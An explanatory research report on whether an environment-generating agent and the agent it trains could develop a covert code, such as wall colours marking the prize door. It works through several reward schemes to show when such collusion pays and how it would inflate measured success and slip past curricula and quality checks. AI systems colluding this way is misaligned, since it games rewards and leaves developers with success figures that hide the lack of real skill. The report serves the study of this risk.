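# Covert signalling between environment-generating agents and the agents they train

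## What is an environment generator, and what would a hidden channel to its trainee look like?

An environment generator is a program that builds the levels, tasks or simulated worlds in which a learning agent practises. People often write the generator by hand and leave it fixed, but in some training systems it is itself a learning agent that changes what it builds according to how the other agent performs. The two agents might then develop a private code, in which the generator marks its levels with some feature that looks irrelevant, and the agent in training reads the mark and collects its reward without the skill the level was meant to teach. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows this happening from start to finish. Researchers have observed several parts of the process separately, and the case for worrying about it depends on how plausibly those parts could combine.

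Papers on the subject call the generator a teacher, adversary, proposer or designer, and the agent that learns in its levels a student, protagonist or solver. This report uses "generator" and "trainee" throughout.

### Learning from reward

Both parties usually learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, for instance "with a wall ahead and a gap on the left, turn left nine times out of ten". The usual aim, as Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, sets it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up all future rewards and counts later ones for less:

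$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for skill, so a policy that gets the reward by a shortcut still counts as a good policy in training.

An observation is what the agent receives from the environment at a given step, and it often contains much less than the environment's full state. Samvelyan's example is a self-driving car, which has to rely on its cameras and other sensors because nobody can give it complete, live information about the whole city. Such an agent acts on clues, and training will push it to use any clue that predicts reward, including ones that no person would have thought of as clues.

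A curriculum is a choice of which tasks the agent practises on, and when. An agent learns little from tasks that it always fails or always solves, so the right tasks change as it improves. Updating them by hand is slow, which is the main reason for using a generator.

### What the generator chooses and what the trainee sees

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this job its name and its standard formal description. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with some of its settings left open, and an algorithm fills them in to suit the trainee's current policy. The formal object is an "underspecified partially observable Markov decision process", or UPOMDP:

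$$\mathcal{M} = \langle A, O, \Theta, S, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{I}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma \rangle$$

Most of this is the standard description of a reinforcement-learning problem, with actions $A$, observations $O$ and states $S$. The observation function $\mathcal{I}$ determines what the agent sees in each state, $\mathcal{R}$ gives the reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount from the formula above. The addition is $\Theta$, the set of free parameters, which enters through the transition function $\mathcal{T}: S \times A \times \Theta \to \Delta(S)$. The probability of each next state therefore depends on the current state, the agent's action and the chosen settings. Fixing the settings gives one fully defined environment, which the literature calls a level. The generator is a function $\Lambda: \Pi \to \Delta(\Theta^T)$ that takes the trainee's policy and returns a probability distribution over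 sequences of settings, one for each time step.

Environment generators differ in how long they can influence an episode. In Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments, the generator placed the trainee's starting point, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time, and had no influence after that. In their other experiment, the trainee controlled a simulated hopping robot, and the generator applied extra twisting forces to the robot's joints at every time step of the episode.

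The maze set-up also shows how much more information a generator can have than its trainee. The generator's input was a view of the entire grid, plus the time step and some random numbers. The trainee saw only a limited patch around itself and had to explore to find the goal. This gap is deliberate, because exploring is the skill being trained, but it gives the generator information that the trainee could use. Developers can close the gap openly by adding the environment's settings to the trainee's observations, an option Samvelyan notes, so a code is useful only where they have not done this.

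Wall colour is the simplest kind of feature that could carry a hidden channel. In UPOMDP terms, it is an incidental setting, meaning that it affects the trainee's observations but not the rewards or how the task works. The generator could not change wall colour in the mazes, but a block that obstructs no useful route would work nearly as well.

### Generators that are language models

Language models now do much of this work. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into symbolic and neural synthesis. In symbolic synthesis, the environment consists of explicit rules, usually program code, and running the code determines what happens next. In neural synthesis, a neural network replaces the environment and predicts the next screen, text or internal state each time the agent acts.

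*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a recent symbolic system and the closest example here of an environment generator that could signal to its trainee. A single language model writes whole environments as Python programs and also learns to act in them. The paper's minimal example is a word-guessing game. The program picks a secret five-letter word from a list, tells the player only to guess a word in six tries, and returns letter-by-letter feedback. The model does not know which word will come up when it writes such a program. It could still make the opening message differ slightly from word to word, which would signal the secret word to a player that recognised the differences.

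SPADE also trains the model on its design work. The model writes a hint for each environment, and the trainee plays with and without the hint. The difference in return is the reward for the design. Design and play both update the same weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Liu and colleagues point out that most other systems use a generator that is frozen, hand-engineered, or trained on a separate signal.

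*SIMWORLD STUDIO* (2026) describes a generator with frozen weights. A coding agent called SimCoder writes code for a commercial game engine, builds 3D streets and mazes, derives navigation tasks from them and exports the result for training. It adapts to the trainee only through its prompt and a growing library of tools and written instructions. In the experiment that fed the trainee's results back to SimCoder, it raised the difficulty, over eight levels of path length and obstacle density, whenever the trainee's success rate passed a threshold. The trainee's weights did not change either. It was a language model that wrote itself rules after each batch of failures, such as turning around before exploring if the goal is behind it.

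The generator in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a team of prompted models that takes an existing command-line task and makes it harder by adding steps, changing the scenario or requiring a rarer skill. The system keeps a new task if a reference solution passes its tests, an empty solution fails them, and a reviewing model finds no fault with its quality. The generator does not use the trainee's results.

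Other systems fall in between. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model in training redesigns its own practice set between rounds. It reads a summary of its failures at steering several agents across a grid with holes. For each of eight map sizes, it then proposes what share of the maps should have that size, how many cells should be holes, and how many maps should require one agent to wait for another. A conventional search program produces the maps. The designer's weights therefore change from round to round, but the model is rewarded for solving maps, not for designing them. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, 2026), language models write both the environment and the trainee's policy as Python code, in a zero-sum game.

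### The ten-door level

In a toy example, a corridor has ten identical doors, with a prize behind one of them. The trainee may open one door, and then the episode ends. A random draw places the prize, so the generator cannot put it behind the same door every time. The generator sees the result of the draw and then chooses the colour of the corridor walls.

In the ten-door level, a trainee with no information about the prize finds it 10% of the time, however much it practises. The level deliberately contains no legitimate evidence of where the prize is. A realistic level would contain some, such as a map that takes skill to read, and it would be hard to tell how much of a good score came from that skill. In the ten-door level, a success rate reliably above 10% means that information about the prize is reaching the trainee.

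The trainee's success rate depends on the number of colours. Suppose the generator uses $k$ colours and each colour stands for a group of doors. If a group has $n$ doors, its colour comes up in $n/10$ of the levels, and a guess within the group is right $1/n$ of the time. Each colour therefore adds $1/10$ to the success rate, whatever the size of its group, for a total of $k/10$. Two colours double the rate from 10% to 20%, five raise it to 50%, and ten raise it to 100%.

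This works only if three conditions hold. The generator must have useful information, meaning that its choices can depend on where the prize is. Some incidental feature, here the paint, must vary with that information. And the trainee must act on that feature. Which colour stands for which door is an arbitrary convention, like which side of the road a country drives on, and it works only because both sides follow it.

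### Cues, signals and covert signals

Those conditions do not cover how the colours came to match the doors. The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper used this kind of history to define a signal. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) uses a slightly modified version of their definition, in which a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of those effects, and works because the response to it also evolved. If only the receiver's side evolved for the purpose, the feature is a cue. A predator's height is a cue, since predators did not grow tall to warn their prey. If only the sender's side evolved for the purpose, it is coercion, as when one animal pushes another.

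All of these can occur in the corridor, with training in place of evolution. If a careless programmer used the same random number to pick both the door and the paint, the trainee would learn to exploit the match. But nothing shaped the paint for the trainee's benefit, so the colour is a cue and the match is an ordinary bug. If the generator could instead jam nine of the doors shut, any agent would find the prize without learning a code, and the level would just be easy. The colour is a signal only if training shaped the generator to paint that way because of the effect on the trainee, and also shaped the trainee to respond.

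A signal is covert if an observer who doesn't know the code takes it for ordinary variation. Someone who looks through a few hundred of these levels sees corridors in assorted colours, as expected from a generator that is supposed to produce variety. "Covert" describes how the levels look to the observer, so neither agent needs a motive for hiding anything.

Showing that a trainee uses a feature is therefore not enough to show signalling. *Honesty, reliability, and information content of floral signals* (van der Kooi, Reuvers and Spaethe, 2023) makes the same point about flowers. Some flowers give off carbon dioxide when they open because they respire, and pollinators can learn to use it to find nectar. People have trained bees to tell Monet's paintings from Picasso's. An able learner will pick up nearly anything that predicts a reward, so calling something a signal also requires evidence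 about the sender. In the corridor, that would be evidence that the generator's choice of paint shifted because of how the trainee responded to it.

Separating the two random numbers removes the cue permanently. Painting every wall grey would also stop a colour signal, but the training that produced the signal would still be running and may well produce another, for example in the floor tiles.

Cues can also turn into signals. Smit's example is a dog baring its teeth, which at first was only a preparation for biting. Other dogs that noticed it could get out of the way, so dogs that bared their teeth could win without a fight, and selection on both sides turned the movement into a threat. Smit considers it unlikely that signals arise without such a first stage, because sender and receiver would have to change in matching ways at the same moment. A signal in the corridor could develop similarly.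 An untrained generator might happen to use red slightly more often when the prize is behind door three. If the trainee learned this pattern and the generator's reward rose as a result, training would strengthen the pattern.

That last step requires the trainee's results to reach the generator, so it matters how the generator adapts. In Fan and colleagues' system the results never reach it, so any regularity in its tasks can be at most a cue. SimCoder does receive them, and in principle a convention could build up in its written instructions and the trainee's list of rules, although both are plain text that a person can read. Chen and colleagues' designer controls too little to mark individual maps, but if the limits on its settings allow, it could ask that every 7×7 map require a wait and that no 8×8 map do so. The map's size would then reveal part of the answer, though nothing suggests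 that the designer did this. SPADE has the fewest obstacles of this kind, because reinforcement learning trains its generator directly and the generator writes every line of the environment, but this doesn't establish whether its reward would favour a code.

### What a code would cost

Developers build these systems to teach skills, and they judge progress largely by how often the trainee succeeds. With a ten-colour code, the trainee in the corridor goes from 10% to 100% success but learns only what each colour means. In levels coloured by someone else, where colour is unrelated to the prize, its success rate is back at 10%. Liu and colleagues mention in passing the general hazard that a designer that cooperates with the trainee can inflate the trainee's reward without teaching it anything.

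Automatic curricula would make the error worse, because they act on the same numbers. SimCoder moves to harder levels when success passes its threshold, and Fan and colleagues' scheduler moves on once more than six of eight attempts at a task succeed. A trainee using a code would pass these checks without the ability they are supposed to confirm. The usual quality checks would not catch the code either. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking whether an environment is correct are well established, while those for judging diversity, complexity and fidelity are much less developed. The ten-door level would pass a correctness check, because it has a solution and scores that solution properly.

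The published results give some reassurance, because they generally include tests in environments that the generator did not make. On a separate navigation benchmark, the trainee that had practised in SimCoder's adaptive levels succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 72% after practice at a fixed difficulty and 50% with no practice. Dennis and colleagues tested their trainees in human-designed mazes, including one called Labyrinth, where trainees from their adaptive method succeeded in 40% of trials and those trained on randomly generated levels never succeeded. A private code could not have produced those gains, so the trainees must have learned something that carries over to other environments. They may also have learned some habits that work only in their own generator's levels, which tests in other environments cannot rule out.

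## When would a generator gain by telling its trainee the answer?

Training pushes a generator towards whatever raises its own reward, so whether it would colour-code the doors depends largely on how its developers score it. The ten-door level is useful for comparing scoring rules because a trainee can't get better at it without a code. If the generator's reward rises when it starts painting by a code, the code must be the cause. We assume throughout that the trainee earns 1 for finding the prize and 0 otherwise, that the generator incurs no penalty for painting, and that when a colour could indicate several doors, the trainee picks among them at random.

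### Shared and opposed interests

If a generator earns whatever the trainee earns, a code with ten colours raises the average reward of each from 0.1 to 1 per level, and nothing in either reward discourages the code. Such a generator would be a poor teacher even without the code, because if it controlled the doors, it would build levels with only one.

Minimax training reverses the sign, so the generator's reward rises as the trainee's falls. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. The trainee can guarantee itself 0.1 by ignoring the paint, and the generator can hold it to 0.1 by painting at random. If both play well, the trainee therefore gets 0.1, and any code that raised its reward would lower the generator's reward by the same amount. Suppose a pattern arose by accident, and the trainee learned to open door three whenever it saw red. The generator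 would then do best to paint the corridor red only when the prize was behind another door, until the trainee stopped relying on red.

Economists call such messages "cheap talk" and have a general theory of them. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) lists three defining properties: sending the message doesn't itself reduce the sender's payoff, the message doesn't commit the sender to anything, and it need not be true. Wall paint used as a signal has all three properties. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, written for MIT students, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. (An equilibrium here is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone.) In a zero-sum game, every other equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. If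 the two sides want exactly the same thing, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything.

Most generator rewards fall somewhere between those extremes, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out a standard model of the middle ground. In the version that Wolitzky uses as an example, the sender sees a number $\theta$, drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, and the receiver then picks a number. The receiver wants to match $\theta$, the sender wants the receiver to pick $\theta + b$, and each loses the square of the miss. The sender can't credibly report $\theta$ exactly, because the receiver would believe the report and the sender would then exaggerate. What it can credibly report is which of several intervals $\theta$ lies in. The boundaries between intervals have to satisfy

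$$\theta_{n+1} = 2\theta_n - \theta_{n-1} + 4b$$

because a sender exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. With $b = 0.1$, the most it can say is whether $\theta$ is below or above 0.3. The receiver answers 0.15 or 0.65, and a sender at 0.3, who would like 0.4, finds these equally bad. Solving the equation for $N$ intervals gives the condition $2N(N-1)b < 1$, so three messages need a $b$ below 1/12, and from $b = 1/4$ upwards there is nothing useful to say.

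In the corridor too, partly shared interests can support a vague message where they wouldn't support a precise one. The intervals themselves don't carry over, because doors have no natural order.

These results describe equilibria, and learning agents may not reach an informative one even when it exists. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) had pairs of agents divide a pool of items, each with its own hidden values for them, while exchanging arbitrary symbols. Selfish agents failed to negotiate through the symbols, while agents whose rewards took the other's reward into account used them effectively. The selfish agents failed even though some informative talk between them looks possible in theory, since bargainers share an interest in finding a division that both accept. The 2020 survey reports similar failures among self-interested agents in other games. A reward that favours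 using a code is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that agents will learn one.

Minimax rewards, which go up when the trainee does worse, are the only ones that rule out a code. But developers have good reason to give them up, because the surest way to make a trainee fail is to build an impossible level, which teaches it little. In the hopping-robot experiment of Dennis and colleagues, the minimax generator drove the trainee's reward to zero once the generator could push as hard as the robot. In their maze experiments, minimax trainees solved 10% of trials in Labyrinth and none in a second difficult maze, against 40% and 18% for trainees taught with a regret-based reward.

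### Regret

The regret-based alternative is PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. Regret is the gap between the best return achievable in a level and the return the trainee, called the protagonist, gets. Nobody knows the best achievable return, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, and uses its return instead.

1. The generator builds a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play that same level.
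3. The program subtracts the protagonist's return from the antagonist's.
4. The generator and the antagonist get this difference as their reward, and the protagonist gets its negative.

In symbols, with $U^{\theta}(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ in the level with settings $\theta$:

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$$

The generator gets a reward for levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. It gets nothing for an impossible level, because both agents score zero, or for a trivial one. If agents also score higher for finishing faster, the generator gets the most reward for the easiest level that only the antagonist can solve, and this incentive is supposed to produce the curriculum.

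In the ten-door level without a code, both agents score 0.1 on average and regret is 0. If the antagonist can read a ten-colour code and the protagonist can't, regret is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In practice, Dennis and colleagues let both agents play each level several times and subtract the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best, which reduces noise. With four attempts each, the antagonist finds the prize at least once in 34% of levels by luck, so regret would be about 0.24 even without a code, compared with 0.9 with one.

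Regret is defined by comparing the protagonist with an antagonist trained to perfection on the same single level, and such an antagonist would know the right door. Regret in the ten-door level is therefore 0.9 for any protagonist that guesses at random, and practice would not reduce it. A real antagonist plays a stream of different levels and can't know the door, so measured regret starts much lower. A code lets the antagonist reach the score that the definition assumes, so a generator that sets one up arguably makes the regret estimate more accurate.

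The theory behind PAIRED does not forbid this either. Its main theorem is that, in equilibrium, the protagonist has the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The theorem assumes that the generator and the antagonist jointly play a best response to the protagonist, and the proof treats them as a single player in a zero-sum game against it. Coordination between them is therefore part of the design, and a private code is one way to achieve it.

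The generator's problem is that the protagonist sees the same walls and scores higher by reading the code, so training will push it to learn the code too. Once it has learned five of the ten colours and still guesses on the rest, it scores 0.55 and regret has halved to 0.45. When it has learned all ten, regret is 0 again. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that, because the protagonist can always copy the antagonist's policy, the antagonist cannot do better on any level in equilibrium.

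A generator might still gain before equilibrium, which may be all of training, since learning agents often don't converge. It could change what the colours mean each time the protagonist catches up. A protagonist that still acted on the old meanings might then score 0, and if the antagonist had already adapted, regret would be 1. But the antagonist would have to learn each new code faster, and PAIRED gives it no obvious advantage, since both agents have the same kind of network and play the same levels. In the hopping-robot experiment they also felt the same forces, which the generator chose without seeing the robot's state, so it had little information to pass to either of them. The agents start from different random weights, however, so a generator might find colours that happen to suit the antagonist's habits. It might also exploit any rule that treats the agents differently. For example,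 Dennis and colleagues considered giving the protagonist fewer steps than the antagonist to reach the goal, and a generator could then raise regret without a hidden code by building long routes. The PAIRED project also recorded a failure, not fully explained, that may have involved some such favouritism.

So regret gives the generator a reason to tell the antagonist the answer and hide it from the trainee, which is almost the reverse of sharing a private code with the trainee. The trainee may still learn the code. If the program compares average scores, the generator then earns 0 with or without the code, so nothing in its reward would make it stop using it. If the program uses the antagonist's best attempt, the generator would do better to go back to random paint, which earned it about 0.24 in the example above.

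Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web*, removed the fixed alliance. Their generator builds websites for two agents, A and P, and treats whichever scores higher as the antagonist:

$$\text{Regret} = \max\{R^A, R^P\} - \tfrac{1}{2}(R^A + R^P)$$

The generator's reward is half the gap between the two agents' scores. If only one agent reads the code, the generator earns 0.45, whichever agent it is. The generator is therefore not permanently allied with either agent, but it still gains from any code that one learns before the other. Evidence is mixed on whether dropping the permanent alliance hurts training. In Dennis and colleagues' mazes, this method and another that broke the alliance both did worse than the original. On web tasks, Gur and colleagues' version clearly beat the original, though they had also added a rule that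 penalises complex websites when the agents can't solve them.

### A target solve rate

Many generators of tasks for language models earn the most when the trainee succeeds at some intermediate rate. In Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, one language model writes tasks, such as problems that require calls to software tools, and another tries to solve them. The generator's reward for a batch of tasks with success rate $\hat{p}$ is

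$$R_{\text{env}}(\hat{p}) = \exp(-\beta(\hat{p} - \alpha)^2)$$

where $\alpha$ is the target, which they set to 0.5, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the reward falls away from it.

With no code, the ten-door level has a success rate of 0.1 and gives the generator a reward of $\exp(-0.16\beta)$. With a different colour for each door, the success rate is 1 but the reward falls to $\exp(-0.25\beta)$, so the generator does worse by telling the trainee everything than by telling it nothing. The generator's best plan is to use five colours, each standing for a pair of doors. This raises the trainee's success rate from 0.1 to 0.5 with no gain in skill, and gives the generator the maximum reward of 1. A choice among five colours carries log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while naming the door would take about 3.3.

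Guo and colleagues justify the target by calculating that, under some simplifying assumptions, the strength of the trainee's training signal is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the trainee's chance of success. This is largest when $p$ is 0.5. In the corridor, the five-colour code raises $p(1-p)$ from 0.09 to 0.25, which makes the signal nearly three times stronger, but the code is the only thing left for the trainee to learn.

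Such a code would be hard to start in their system because the generator doesn't learn from batches with a success rate more than 0.1 away from the target. If the first traces of a code moved success from 0.10 to 0.12, most batches would still fall outside that band, and the generator wouldn't learn from them. Some small batches would fall inside it by luck. In a batch of four corridors, a guessing trainee finds exactly two prizes about 5% of the time. In some of these batches, the paint would happen to fit the trainee's habits, and learning from them could slowly strengthen the fit. A penalty for straying from the original model would hold this back further.

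During training, the trainee's success on the generated tasks rose from 0.138 to between 0.4 and 0.6. A two-door code would produce much the same curve, but it wouldn't improve the trainee's performance on ALFWorld, an outside benchmark in which agents follow written instructions in a simulated environment. Success there rose from 14.2% to 54.5%. Most of what the trainee learned must therefore have been real skill, though the result doesn't exclude a small leak as well.

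The target need not be one half. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, have one language model put bugs into real software and then, in a second role, repair them. For a valid bug that a share $s$ of the repair attempts fix, the bug-writing role earns

$$r(s) = \begin{cases} -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

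On paper, the best bug is one that almost nobody can fix. But the system makes only eight attempts at each bug, and if the true chance of a repair is tiny, all eight will probably fail. So the generator has to maximise its expected reward over the possible numbers of successes $k$, given a true solve rate $p$ and $G$ attempts:

$$R(p) = \sum_{k=0}^{G} \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k}\, r(k/G)$$

For this reward and $G = 8$, the sum simplifies to $1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$. Wei and colleagues report that it peaks at $p$ around 0.2, but setting the derivative to zero gives 0.26. They also analyse rewards of the form $s^a(1-s)^b$, which peak at $s = a/(a+b)$. With many attempts, the best target rate is close to this value, which is 0.5 when $a = b$ and 0.2 when $a = 1$ and $b = 4$.

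In the ten-door level, this generator would earn about 0.05 per level with no code. It would earn 0.34 with two colours, each marking five doors, and 0.35 with three colours, marking groups of three, three and four. With five colours it would earn only 0.09, and with ten it would lose 0.8. The trainee, however, gains from every extra colour. Their interests align up to a solve rate of about a quarter and conflict above it, and partly shared interests of this kind support a vague message.

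Also, a vague message helps the generator only while the trainee keeps varying its guesses. All eight attempts are at the same task, so a trainee that always opened the same door in its group would succeed either eight times or not at all, and the generator would get −0.8 in both cases. Guo and colleagues average over a batch of different tasks, so the problem doesn't arise there.

A code also has to compete with honest ways of reaching the target. A generator free to change the number of doors could get a 50% success rate by building two, and its reward would be the same. For a code to have an advantage, the honest adjustment must be unavailable or harder to learn. Quality rules could create that situation. Wei and colleagues require each bug to touch a minimum number of files and break a minimum number of tests, which sets a floor on difficulty. If bugs at the floor were still too hard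 for the trainee, a discreet clue would be one of the few ways left to raise the solve rate. (Their appendix also describes how a generator with enough freedom could fix the solve rate without the trainee's help.)

### Learning progress and hints

Another option is to reward the generator for the trainee's improvement, meaning its success after some practice minus its success before. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier system, Absolute Zero, as proposing coding tasks that maximise its own learning progress. They adapted their solve-rate formula from that system's reward, which suggests that the reward was meant to encourage progress but was calculated from the solve rate.

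A generator rewarded for measured progress can still gain by signalling the answer in the ten-door level. The level has nothing to teach, so without a code the trainee makes no progress and the generator earns no reward. Suppose instead that the generator uses a ten-colour code, and the trainee learns one colour at a time and guesses at random on the rest. Each new colour adds 0.09 to the trainee's success rate, which rises in even steps from 0.1 to 1. The generator collects a total reward of 0.9, and the success curve looks just like that of a trainee gradually mastering a skill.

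Once the trainee has learned all the colours, the generator stops receiving reward. It could then reassign the colours so that every old meaning was wrong, which would drop success from 1 to 0 and let it rise again. If the program counts only rises in success, the generator can repeat this forever and keep gaining reward. If falls count against the generator, they cancel the rises, and its total reward over the whole of training can never exceed 0.9.

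In SPADE, the designer's reward is the difference that a written hint makes to the trainee's return. The designer writes the program before the random draw, so an honest hint can't name the door, and without a code the hint doesn't improve the return. Suppose the program paints the corridor a colour that encodes the door, and the hint gives the key, such as "red means door three". The trainee then scores 1 with the hint and 0.1 without it, so the designer's reward is 0.9. This is the same calculation as in PAIRED, with the hinted trainee in the antagonist's place. The reward would also disappear in the same way, because the hint makes no difference once the trainee has memorized the key. A person could catch this version by reading the hints.

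### The meta-game of learning

Researchers noticed this general problem in the 1990s, in programs that learned by playing themselves. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a backgammon player by repeatedly making a slightly altered copy of the current champion, having the two play a few games, and shifting the champion a little towards the copy if the copy won. After 100,000 rounds, the champion won 40% of its games against a fairly strong public program. Self-play had disappointed in many other games, so Pollack and Blair wanted to know why such a simple version worked in backgammon.

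Pollack and Blair treat learning as a second game, a "meta-game of learning", played on top of the first. A teacher asks questions and a student answers them. The teacher is supposed to expose the student's weaknesses, while the student tries to placate the teacher and avoid correction. If the teacher's reward follows the student's too closely, the questions will be too easy, and if it is the opposite of the student's, they may be too hard. With a reward between these extremes, the two may settle into an arrangement that suits both but teaches the student nothing. For example, players might aim for draws, stick to one style of game, or take turns losing on purpose. Pollack and Blair named these equilibria "Mediocre Stable States". Their example from human education is a teacher who asks nothing difficult and gets good evaluations from students who answer everything correctly.

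Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes how two players learning at the same time could develop a kind of "secret pact". If a player's habits steer games into some region X of the possible positions, skill in X becomes more valuable. The player then specialises in X, which makes steering towards X more rewarding still. An opponent that is also learning can break this loop by preparing for X. But if both players can steer, each one's specialisation rewards the other's steering, and the loop may come back stronger.

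The pact Blair and Pollack describe works by narrowing the range of games, so anyone who looked through the games would probably notice. A colour code leaves the variety of levels intact. It also gets around the safeguard they saw in backgammon, where a player that tries to throw a game can't be sure of losing because the dice may turn the position around. The ten-door level has a random draw too, but the generator sees the result before it chooses the paint, so the randomness doesn't disturb the code. Blair and Pollack also point to tasks in which skill spreads gradually. In one simulated contest, two creatures fight over a cube, and a pact to keep it on the left side of the arena would fail because a creature that is good on the left can get better in the middle by small steps. Gradual learning would help less against a code, because a trainee that already finds every prize by colour gets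 no extra reward for learning to read a map.

This was a hypothesis about why backgammon is easy to learn. They supported it by estimating the chance of winning at each stage of the game, which typically stayed between about 15% and 85% until the two sides' pieces had passed each other. They did not observe any players colluding. *Modeling Human Learning as a Cooperative Multi Agent Interaction*, a follow-up by Davies and Sklar on human classrooms, reduces the meta-game to hard or easy questions and right or wrong answers. A right answer to an easy question is "verification", a wrong answer to a hard one is "frustration", and a right answer to a hard one counts as learning. Many automatic curricula also infer learning from right answers to hard questions. A code would make that inference unreliable, because a student who had learned only the code could still answer hard questions correctly.

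The table gives the generator's average reward per level, except in the row on rising success, which gives a total over training. The two rows on regret compare the agents' average scores.

| What the generator earns | No code | Most profitable code | Who needs to read it | When the incentive ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainee's success | 0.1 | 1 (ten colours) | The trainee | Never |
| The trainee's failure | −0.1 | None: any useful code lowers the reward | Nobody | There is none |
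| Regret in PAIRED | 0 | 0.9 (ten colours) | The antagonist only | When the trainee learns the code |
| Regret in Gur and colleagues' version | 0 | 0.45 (ten colours) | Either agent, but not both | When the other agent learns the code |
| Closeness to a 50% solve rate, as in Guo and colleagues' system | exp(−0.16β) | 1 (five colours) | The trainee | When honest changes in difficulty reach the target as easily |
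| A low but non-zero solve rate, as in Wei and colleagues' system | 0.05 | 0.35 (three colours) | A trainee that varies its guesses | When honest changes in difficulty reach the target as easily |
| Rises in the trainee's success | 0 | 0.9 in total (ten colours) | The trainee, a little at a time | When the trainee knows every colour, or never if falls cost nothing |
| The benefit of a hint, as in SPADE | 0 | 0.9 (ten colours, with the key in the hint) | The trainee, but only with the hint | When the trainee no longer needs the hint |

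## Can two learning agents invent a code that nobody designed?

In experiments since 2016, agents that began with random settings and no list of words have learned to communicate with each other. They have also failed to do so in many cases where a code would have benefited both. Most of these failures come from a difficulty at the start of learning, which a game with two signals is enough to show.

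### The Lewis signalling game

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described a game for two players. A sender sees which of several states the world is in and chooses a signal that has no meaning in advance. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both earn 1 if the act suits the state and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the ten-door corridor has only two doors, left and right, and two colours of paint, red and blue. The prize is behind either door with equal probability. The sender paints the corridor red with probability $p$ when the prize is on the left and $q$ when it is on the right. The receiver opens the left door with probability $u$ when it sees red and $v$ when it sees blue. Averaging over the possible combinations of door and colour gives an expected reward of

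$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p - q)(u - v)$$

Let $x = p - q$ and $y = u - v$ be the two brackets. Then $x$ measures how much the paint depends on the prize, and $y$ measures how much the receiver's choice depends on the paint. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) named these two kinds of dependence positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if another agent's message changes its behaviour. The reward rises above one half only if both are present and $x$ and $y$ have the same sign.

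Two codes are perfect, earning 1 every time, and nothing in the game favours either. Red means left when $x = y = 1$ and right when $x = y = -1$.

Suppose each agent keeps adjusting its probabilities in whatever direction raises the reward, by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope for the sender depends only on $y$, and the slope for the receiver depends only on $x$. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

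$$x_{n+1} = x_n + 0.1\,y_n, \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + 0.1\,x_n$$

1. At the start, the receiver ignores the paint, so $y = 0$. By accident, the sender paints red in 51% of left-door levels and 49% of right-door levels, so $x = 0.02$.
2. After one update, $y$ is 0.002, because red now slightly favours the left door. The sender has not changed, since nobody was listening.
3. From then on, each agent's lean strengthens the other's, and $x + y$ grows by 10% per update.
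4. After 24 updates, $x$ and $y$ are both about 0.1, but the success rate is still only 50.5%. After 36 updates it is 55%, and after 48 it is 97%.

The reward leads the agents to develop a code, but which code they develop depends on chance. If the accident had gone the other way, the same process would have made red mean right. If the two agents start with conflicting biases, the larger bias determines the code.

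Success barely improves for most of this process and then rises steeply. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016) found a similar pattern in a riddle about prisoners. The prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a message only by setting a light switch, and must announce when everyone has been there. The agents did roughly as well as agents with the switch disabled for about 3,500 episodes, and then began to outscore them.

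### Why a code is hard to start

The calculation above gave both agents the exact slope of the reward. Real agents have to estimate it from individual attempts, which are noisy. If $y$ is 0.02 and the prize is on the left, the sender succeeds 51% of the time with red and 49% with blue. The sender needs about 5,000 attempts with each colour before that difference is twice the chance variation, and the receiver is changing in the meantime. If $y$ is exactly 0, both colours succeed equally often, so more attempts don't help.

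*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar case. A sender and a receiver each hold a private binary digit, and only the receiver acts. They earn +1 if the two digits and the action add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Until they share a code, every message and every action earns an average reward of 0. If the receiver misreads a useful message, the reward can be negative, and training then discourages the sender from using that message.

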